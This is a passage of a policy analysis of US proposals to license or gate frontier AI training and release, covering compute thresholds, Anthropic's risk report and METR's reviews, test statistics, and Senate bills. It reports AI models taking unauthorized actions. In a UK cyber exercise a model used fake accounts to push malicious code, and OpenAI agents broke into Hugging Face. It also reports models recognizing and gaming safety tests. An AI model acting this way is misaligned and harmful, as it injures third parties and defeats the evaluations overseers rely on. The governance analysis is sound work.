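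The compute threshold also becomes less accurate every year. Salvador cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months. At that rate, after four years a company could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.6 × 10²⁴, one sixty-fourth as many. Chip performance per dollar was also doubling about every two years. Together, these trends would cut the cost of such a model from more than $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million in 2028.

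The agency would therefore have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability, until it was regulating anyone with a few chips, but raise it to keep its workload manageable. Salvador suggests several thresholds, with simple reporting at the lowest and full certification at the highest, and would let the agency adjust them. Whether it should raise or lower them depends on the danger. If a model is dangerous because it is ahead of society's defenses, the agency can raise the threshold as those defenses improve. But when the danger is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a cheaper model with the same ability is at least as worrying, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

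Finally, certification could slow American companies so much that they lose their lead. Salvador hopes that planning the tests during training will save time, and that reviews will get faster with experience. The FDA's median review of a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Salvador treats delay mostly as a drawback to minimize.

### Ways around the training gate

Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors had described similar gates a year earlier, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but only as an option. They considered licensing the strictest of several ways to enforce safety standards, above voluntary certification and fines, and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. Their precedents for control before a product is finished were experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly, and dangerous germs and toxins, whose holders must register and accept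 inspections. Their list of possible future standards included avoiding large jumps in ability between model generations, which would directly limit the pace of development.

The co-authors admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. They also said regulators should eventually consider more than compute, since better data and algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less of it. Salvador supplied the missing procedure but kept compute as the main filter, which had several weaknesses by 2026.

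One problem is that a model can improve after training. Salvador's count includes fine-tuning, but it misses gains from the software around a model, such as a program that runs the model many times and submits only the best answer. Tests after release might detect the improvement, but the training gate can no longer prevent it. If the count restarted at zero whenever a company resumed training an existing model, the company could also pass the threshold in small steps without asking for permission.

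A limit on results would avoid some of these problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Such a limit could apply to an efficient run that stayed below a compute threshold. It would not cover advances outside pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges, and Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could game it. Pachocki's data also offer some support for a training gate, because they show that pretraining gains have accelerated remarkably over the past year or so.

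Companies can also learn a great deal from many smaller runs. A company could carry out 20 runs of 5 × 10²⁵ operations each without needing permission for any of them, even though together they would use 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold. Salvador's proposal that cloud companies verify their customers' identities would make it harder to split one model's training between two suppliers, but it would not affect these runs, because each produces a separate model. Some might be specialists for particular jobs, and others might be experiments that show the company how to get more from a later run. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on research compute would probably count most of these runs.

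AI systems that do AI research could make all these problems worse. Salvador assumed companies released a new generation of models every one to two years, and automated research could shorten that considerably. If it also cut the halving time for compute from 8 months to 2, a threshold would lose as much accuracy in one year as it would in four under Salvador's figures.

The ban on uncertified internal use deals with automated research better than the training gate does, because it keeps the newest model out of the research. But the company's AI agents could continue the research using the previous model, which the agency has already certified.

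### How much time the gate would buy

The AI Futures Project measures pacing by when AI above a given level of ability appears in a country or worldwide. By that measure, delaying a training run matters only if it also delays the ability, and a recent example suggests that the two delays can differ greatly.

Anthropic, for example, has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security or safety incident prompted the decision. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

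The forecasting model represents a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. It gives dates for a series of milestones. The AI Futures Project defines the "automated coder" milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Later milestones are an AI that fully automates AI research and one that can do nearly all white-collar work. The forecasters estimate a policy's effect by comparing the dates with and without it.

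The six-week delay happens only once, and it amounts to just a few days mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Even at the rate of progress Salvador cites from 2024, six weeks of improvements in algorithms would let the company get about 13% more out of the same computing power.

Anthropic's second promise, which may matter more, is that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short wait repeated for each model can therefore delay progress more than a longer wait that happens once. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing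 to pace the frontier*, still considers 14 days absurdly little. He compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days is less certain than it looks. In spring 2026, after only three months, one of the project's forecasters moved the median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasting model may still be useful for comparing policies, because an error in the date could affect both sides about equally. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow research, but it is separate from the pretraining delay that Lifland's group modeled.

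OpenAI also paused its model training for a while after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed such voluntary steps but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic had similarly said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and credibly showed that they had slowed (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). A training gate that bound every US developer, with inspectors to enforce it, would meet these conditions within the United States.

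If every US developer had to put off one pretraining run by six weeks, dangerous capabilities would probably arrive much less than six weeks late. This is mainly because research would continue at every company, and developers could run extra experiments on the chips that were waiting for a blocked run.

The full scheme in *Certified Safe* would do more, because it would apply to every large run and keep each new model out of internal research until the agency had certified it. In practice this would resemble the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes. Using the same forecasting model, Lifland estimates that Amodei's wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. But this estimate assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Salvador would let companies make some updates to a certified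 model without stopping its use. Unless certification took longer than 90 days, the scheme might well delay full automation by less than two months.

Gould and Bostock note that Amodei has argued an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Reviews alone are unlikely to take that long. To delay development by even a year, the board would have to keep refusing permission or halting runs until companies produced better evidence. A long series of refusals could also use up the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

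Lifland, who would accept part of that downside, thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

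## What proof of safety would look like

A board that refuses permission until a company produces better evidence has to know what that evidence would be. In 2026 the nearest thing to an answer was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models. The report, published on August 14, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 15. Outside experts reviewed the argument in October. Anthropic was not applying for a licence, but an applicant would probably submit something similar.

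### The claim and the review

A misaligned model might, for example, do deliberately poor safety research inside the company while appearing to try. Anthropic's argument that this will not end in catastrophe is a safety case built from eight claims, which come down mainly to these:

- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide;
- the misbehavior that Anthropic knows about would do little harm;
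- severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behavior, and the expected harm is low if it appears only in certain situations;
- if a model did turn out to be misaligned, safeguards would probably still prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic has four lines of evidence against pervasive hidden misalignment in its models: its experience with earlier models, its work with adversarially designed training, how it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic says two of the four make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". The four are stronger together if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a badly misaligned model. The chance that all four miss it is 0.8% if the misses are independent, but still 30% if a single cause makes all four fail together.

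*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

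A reviewer can agree with a company's safety conclusion but find the company's evidence inadequate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The argument relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that Claude Opus 4.6, by then on sale, could automate research in any key field. A company that needs approval before releasing a model can't offer this second kind of evidence, because the public hasn't used the model yet.

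A safety case that rests on a model's limited abilities also goes out of date quickly. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low" in February and "low" in August, and its best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between strong models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, its developer has to show that it won't, which was the weaker part of Anthropic's case.

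### The same file under three rules

Anthropic would almost certainly have received permission on the basis of this file if the regulator could refuse only by proving the models dangerous. The most damaging evidence comes from a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. These actions are alarming, but the usual cyber safeguards were off, and the actions fall well short of proving that the model would cause a catastrophe.

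A regulator with this burden would also depend on the company for most of its evidence. In a list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's leaked draft bill seems to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

Senators are discussing a duty of reasonable care, which would focus on the company's conduct. Anthropic would probably meet that standard on misalignment, perhaps with conditions, because it monitored its models, admitted weaknesses in its argument and let outsiders criticize it. Other parts of its record would be harder to defend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company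 also disclosed a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

A company can take every precaution its industry knows and still release a dangerous model, so ordinary care is a low standard for safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

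Whether Anthropic could prove that its models were safe would depend on the standard of proof. METR's best guess would support Anthropic if the company only had to show that the risk was more likely low than not, but Anthropic would fail if it had to rule out misalignment with confidence. The regulator would also have to define "low". Cotra, who works at METR, complains that companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

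Outsiders would find it hard to check the regulator's decision. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A regulator could read such evidence in confidence, but scientists outside the company would have to trust the regulator's judgment. Cotra would rather have evaluators publish as much of the evidence as they can, which would also make it easier to tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

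### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the regulator defines "low" as fewer than one dangerous failure per million tasks. The developer gives the model *n* independent tasks representative of real use, and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. At any higher failure rate, the model would pass every task less than one time in 20.

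Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 tests and no failures, the bound is 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests. A single failure in those three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million. The developer would then need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to one in a million.

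Three million patients would be far too many for a drug trial, but software is easier to test. If each test took an hour, 10,000 copies of a model could finish three million tests in under two weeks, so the number of tests would barely slow a developer.

A failure rate of one in a million may be far too high. At that rate, a model that performs 100 million tasks a year would fail about 100 times. To show that it should expect fewer than one failure in *N* uses, the developer needs to run about 3*N* tests without a failure.

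Making the tests representative is harder than running them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search found four, or one per 120 million transcripts. This number is meaningless as a failure rate, because a model can't break into an outside system without a connection to it, and the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. In the British exercise, where testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, about a fifth of the runs went wrong. That figure doesn't describe ordinary use either, because it comes from one kind of hacking task with the safeguards off.

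### Models that recognize tests

A clean record can also mislead if the model can detect tests. Suppose it detects a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in real use. Only (1 − *r*)*n* of the tests then count, and the upper bound becomes 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). If *r* is 99%, three million clean tests count as only 30,000, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model detects every test, no number of tests is enough. The developer usually doesn't know *r*, so it can't simply correct for it.

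This can happen without the model planning it. Developers train models to do well on tests, and tests often have telltale features, such as an oddly tidy computer network. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

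The British exercise has led to a dispute about why newer models behaved better in testing. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether the improvement in newer models came from better training or from the models detecting that they were being evaluated. A regulator would have good evidence for approving the newer models if training explains the improvement, but would have learned almost nothing about how they will behave in use if they were detecting the test.

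A model can also mistake reality for a test. In all four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model may attack a simulated target that it would leave alone if it knew the target was real, so bad test results can overstate the danger in ordinary use. These incidents still affected the owners of real systems.

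Testers can make tests harder to recognize by copying tasks from real use, and they can study a model's internal activity for signs of suspicion. Neither method gives a reliable value of *r*.

### Weighing harm against delay

Regulators will rarely have anything like proof that a model is safe, so they need a way to decide without it. One rule is to delay a release when the harm the delay is expected to prevent, *f* × *p* × *H*, is greater than the loss it would cause, *C*. Here *p* is the probability that releasing the model now causes a catastrophe, *H* is the harm from that catastrophe, and *f* is the fraction of the risk that the delay would remove.

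Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, a three-month delay would cost society $5 billion in lost benefits, and testing and repairs during those months would halve the risk. If *p* is the probability that the model would cause the catastrophe without the delay, waiting is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.1%. If the evidence is so poor that *p* could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the delay would prevent between $0.5 billion and $50 billion of expected harm. A regulator that has to prove danger will tend to use the low estimate and approve the model. If the developer has to prove safety, the regulator will use the high estimate and wait.

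If reviewers would learn nothing and the developer would fix nothing during a three-month wait, *f* is zero and the wait is pointless, however dangerous the model is. The regulator should then compare the total expected harm, *p* × *H*, with the model's total benefit, and either approve the model or refuse it until something changes. A foreign developer can also reduce *f* by releasing an equally dangerous model during the wait.

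The rule makes people state their assumptions, but it will not settle arguments about values. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations could set *H* so high that even a tiny risk justifies a long delay, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon would count a three-month delay as a much greater loss.

### What a developer can show before training

A developer applying for a license to train a model has no model to test yet, but it can still offer evidence about its forecasts, its security and its ability to stop.

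Regulators can judge forecasts by the company's record. If a developer gave 90% ranges for 20 earlier test results, about 18 of the results should have fallen inside them. If only 12 did, the regulator should assume the next ranges are also too narrow. A good forecast would be especially useful while safety cases rest on the model's limited abilities, because it could show that the planned model will probably stay within abilities reviewers already understand. But forecasts are least reliable when the stakes are highest. Anthropic concedes that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might begin to improve itself rapidly.

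Security is easier to demonstrate in advance. The regulator can hire people to attack the data center, and can check whether the company isolates its experiments properly and notices when something goes wrong. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January and which its first search had missed. It then searched far more widely and notified everyone affected.

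A plan for stopping should name the results that would halt training, the people who can order a halt and the time it would take. The regulator could ask the company to rehearse the plan. The regulator would also have to make it binding, because a company can rewrite a voluntary plan. Calvin complains that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. If the plan were a condition of a licence, the company would need the regulator's consent to weaken it.

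### Should developers have to prove safety?

The main argument for putting the burden of proving safety on developers is that they have the model, the test records and the staff who understand both. They also collect the revenue from a release, while other people would suffer much of the harm from an accident. If inconclusive evidence led to approval, a company would have a reason not to search thoroughly for problems. American drug law has put that burden on manufacturers since 1938.

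The objection is that nobody can currently meet a demanding version of this standard. METR's verdict on Anthropic's 186-page report suggests that even a company that works hard on its safety case can't confidently rule out misalignment. If a licence required developers to rule it out, every application for a highly capable model would fail. The law would in effect be a ban, and legislators might pass it without having debated one. Westover fears that a regulator under pressure might instead approve dangerous models.

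Supporters of licensing can reply that a safety case has to cover only a stated use, and may rely on the model's limited abilities, on safeguards or on good alignment. Anthropic's July models might have passed because of their limited abilities. This reply will weaken as models improve. A developer writing its own safety case also chooses which claims to defend. Cotra would put more effort into open-ended investigations, in which outsiders form their own hypotheses about the risk and look for evidence.

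Another option is to make the standard depend on the possible harm. In the example above, if the worst outcome would cost $100 billion instead of $10 trillion, the risk at which waiting becomes worthwhile rises from 0.1% to 10%. The developer of a model that clearly can't cause a catastrophe would only have to show that, so most developers could carry on. The strictest standard would apply to the few strongest models and might well amount to a ban on them until the science improves. People who want to slow frontier development would see that as the purpose of the law, but they should say so when they propose it.

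The regulator could also approve a model for limited uses. By the 3*N* rule, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure for approval to cover 10,000 supervised tasks, but 300 million for 100 million tasks. Tests for a few known uses are easier to make representative, and the results can support a later application for wider use, as early drug trials do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* rates catastrophic harm from misalignment as more likely through use inside the company than through outside use. The developer's own use of a model may therefore not be the natural limited use to allow first, even though it involves fewer people than a public release.

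## Senate proposals to control the release of models

US senators have been proposing controls on frontier AI since 2023, but most of their bills would not make a developer prove that its model is safe. The developer would have to run tests, hand over the model or wait. Four texts show the range:

- Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short outline in September 2023, preserved as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).
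- Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in December 2024.
- Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025.
- Mark Warner introduced the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) in July 2026.

| | 2023 framework | S. 5616 | S. 2938 | S. 5061 |
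|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses | General-purpose models, and models for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work, above 10²⁶ operations | All models above 10²⁶ operations | Models good at tasks that pose a serious risk |
| Gate | Possibly development | Release | Release | Release |
| Burden of proof | Company shows that it has safety programs | Government finds that risks are too high | No finding of safety needed | No finding of safety needed |
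| If officials don't answer | Not stated | Release probably goes ahead | Unclear | Release goes ahead |
| Time limit | None | 90 days for a review | None | 21 days' access before release |
| Penalty | Not stated | Up to $1 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for releasing a forbidden model | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day |
| Appeal | Not stated | To the Commerce Secretary | None | Only against having to register |

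### From a licence to a veto

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework is the only one of the four proposals that calls for licensing outright. It appeared four months after OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee. The licensing requirement would apply to companies "developing" advanced models, so a company might need a licence before training one.

The framework would license companies rather than individual models. To get a licence, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. As long as it maintained these programs, it could apparently train as many models as it liked. That would delay a new company once and barely slow an established one. The framework also calls for companies to register information about their models. A strict regulator might turn this into a check on each model, but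 the outline is too short to show whether the framework would allow that.

Romney's bill gives officials a veto over each release. A new office in the Commerce Department would design a test of how much a model adds to people's ability to create biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. The developer would run the test, send in the results and give notice that it wanted to release the model. The head of the office, an under secretary, could then decide whether to start a review.

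A review would have to end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice, and the developer would hear the result within another five days. If the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the under secretary could forbid its release but would have to explain why. The developer could then ask for a second review, also limited to 90 days, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would have 90 days to decide.

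The government formally bears the burden of proof, because the under secretary must find a risk before forbidding anything. In practice, the words "insufficiently mitigated" could shift much of the burden to the developer. If test results were weak, an official could conclude that the developer had not shown enough mitigation, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

The bill bars the release of a model only after the under secretary has forbidden it. It does not expressly require the developer to wait for the review, so a company might submit its results one day and release the model the next. The Commerce Secretary could close this gap, because the bill allows regulations on timing. The office could also gain time by refusing to accept an incomplete notice, much as Frances Kelsey did with the thalidomide application.

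The veto covers only the listed threats, so the office could not require tests for any other danger, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The veto also covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", so companies could use their models internally without a review. Other parts of the bill would apply earlier, requiring developers to follow government standards for adversarial testing during training and to protect their models from theft, and requiring owners of very large data centers to report them. At full theoretical speed, the smallest data center covered could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

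Romney introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

### Tests that nobody has to pass

S. 2938 would prohibit the release of a covered model unless its developer takes part in an Energy Department "evaluation program" and, on request, hands over code, training data, model weights and details of how it trained the model. The program would run classified tests, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but the bill does not require developers to pass them.

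The department would then give the developer a report on the risks and suggest ways to contain them. It could not forbid a release because of the results, so a developer whose model failed every test would still have complied with the law.

Even so, the bill could cause delay because it does not define "participate". The Energy Secretary might argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over, or might keep asking for more material. This reading stretches the text, which describes a program that "offers" testing. But the bill sets no deadline for the tests and gives developers no way to appeal, and one that ignored the Secretary would risk at least $1 million a day.

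Unlike the Trump administration's 2026 measures, S. 2938 would let the government examine unreleased models. Its definition of a developer includes anyone taking "steps to initiate a training run", and a company that refuses to take part would face the daily fine even if it never releases the model. The department could therefore find out about a dangerous internal model, but the bill would not let it stop the company from using the model. It is somewhat unclear when the duty begins, because the bill defines a covered system as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations.

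The list of dangers to study is very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one. Such a broad definition does little harm in a program that only collects data, but it would let officials refuse almost any licence if it were a ground for refusal.

The Energy Secretary could propose replacing the compute threshold, but the change would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Salvador cites a rate at which better algorithms halve the necessary compute every eight months. At that rate, by the end of the seven-year program a company could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 7 × 10²², or roughly one 1,400th as many. The Secretary would have no quick way to bring such a model under the law.

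Hawley and Blumenthal still pursued licensing in their bill. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended "licensing requirements". The program would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

In September 2026, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote after a series of break-ins by AI agents. They wrote in their letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

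### Early access for the government

Warner's bill would make the voluntary access in President Trump's June order mandatory. A provider would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights and the software needed to run them at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could test the model against their own systems in a secure setting. The NSA would then send the provider nonbinding guidance.

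The law firm King & Spalding, in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, describes this bill as a compulsory checkpoint without a formal licence. Under the bill, the NSA could not hold the model back after the 21 days, even if it had found something alarming.

The bill defines the models it covers by what they can do, or could do after modification, so better algorithms would not make the definition obsolete. A new board of officials and outside experts, some from AI companies, would develop the tests for whether a model is covered. A developer might not know whether the law applied to a model until after building and testing it.

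The penalties look weak. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, and the minimum fine of $100,000 is less than 0.4% of that. The Attorney General would also have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before enforcing the law. A company could therefore release a model early, wait for the notice and then comply without paying anything. Withdrawing published weights would achieve little, because other people would already have copies.

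PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists the bill only as introduced. A rival proposal, the AI Risk Management and Security Act, would have required 45 days of access to models before their release. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it on September 29.

### The talks over a blocking power

Cruz was also negotiating a bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have given developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could have challenged that decision in federal court, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The bill would also have stopped states from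 enforcing some of their AI laws.

Three days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Rozen reported that the Commerce Secretary might also get the power to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and to send government auditors to test its products. Rozen could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

The negotiators had not decided how much power the government should have. It matters whether officials could block a model with a letter or would first need a judge's order. Both versions would be "reviewable in court", but the first would delay releases far more, and the company would lose sales while it sued. Under the second, the model could go on sale unless officials acted quickly and had good evidence.

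The talks stalled within weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that his committee could not take up the bill until the session after the November elections.

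Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for cyber, biological and nuclear dangers. She has also published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In exit polls cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), more than half of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Hickok and Rotenberg want the new majority to work in public, unlike in 2023, when the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer conducted much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors.

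AI has become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. In a letter of November 19, John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for a "day-one plan" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested a special committee on AI, support for third-party evaluators, and possibly a ban on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Such a ban would restrict research inside the companies much more than any of the four texts would.

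Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer, replied with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them legally liable for the risks they create. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that Van Hollen also wants a joint congressional committee. The plan, as Giella describes it, does not require a licence.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hickenlooper expects the new Democratic majority to have at most 56 seats, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. In a full Senate, that would require at least 11 Republicans, even if every Democrat voted in favor.

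An analyst quoted in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, because a crisis could overcome the president's opposition. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year. In early December, Congress had enacted none of the proposals described here, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described what Democrats planned to do.

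### Why senators moved away from licences

Between 2023 and 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal went from proposing a licence to proposing a study that might lead to one. The stated reason in their 2025 bill is to base regulation on "empirical testing". A licensing agency needs a standard to apply, and in 2025 nobody had a convincing one for catastrophic risks. Testing first would give the government data and trained staff, but it would also delay a decision on licensing while companies built stronger models.

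Politics probably mattered at least as much. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House from January 2025, and the administration disliked anything that looked like licensing, so a sponsor could more easily win support for a testing requirement than for a permit requirement. Warner's bill also appeared weeks after officials had held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI without clear rules, so giving officials a general power to refuse releases might have looked unattractive.

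Romney's bill contained a veto, the next two bills did not, and one returned in the September talks. Unlike a licence, a veto lets a model go on sale unless officials block it.

Some members of Congress still want stronger control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed requiring permission before development. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies. In the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up federal oversight of both development and deployment.

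### How long each proposal would delay a release

The texts of the proposals allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a developer already spends 30 days on its own tests and preparations between finishing a model and releasing it, and the government's work can overlap with all 30 days.

| Proposal | Wait required | Delay added |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Not stated, perhaps once per company | No estimate possible |
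| S. 5616, no review | None | None |
| S. 5616, one review, if regulations make the developer wait | 95 days | 65 days |
| S. 5616, refusal, second review and appeal | 280 days, plus repairs | 250 days, plus repairs |
| S. 2938 | None stated | None, unless officials treat unfinished tests as non-participation |
| Warner's S. 5061 | 21 days | None |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | 45 days | 15 days |
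| September 2026 talks | None unless officials block the model | None, or as long as the block lasts |

Assuming an overlap could understate the delay, because a developer that changed its model after handing it over might have to start the period again. Even Warner's 21 days could then add a delay. The 280 days in the table, however, assume that officials use every day available to them.

A fixed wait before release would also not make regular releases less frequent. If a company finishes a model every three months and each one waits 45 days, the public still gets a new model every three months, with each arriving 45 days later. The interval between releases grows only if reviews back up or if the company can't start on the next model until it has released the last one.

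None of the three bills would make a company wait before starting its next training run or using a finished model for research. Like other release gates, they would therefore have almost no direct effect on frontier development. S. 5616 and the September talks allowed for refusing a model's release, which could slow development somewhat by cutting the company's income.

### Is approval a prior restraint on speech?

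A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance. American courts are much more hostile to such orders than to penalties after publication. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that publication would harm national security.

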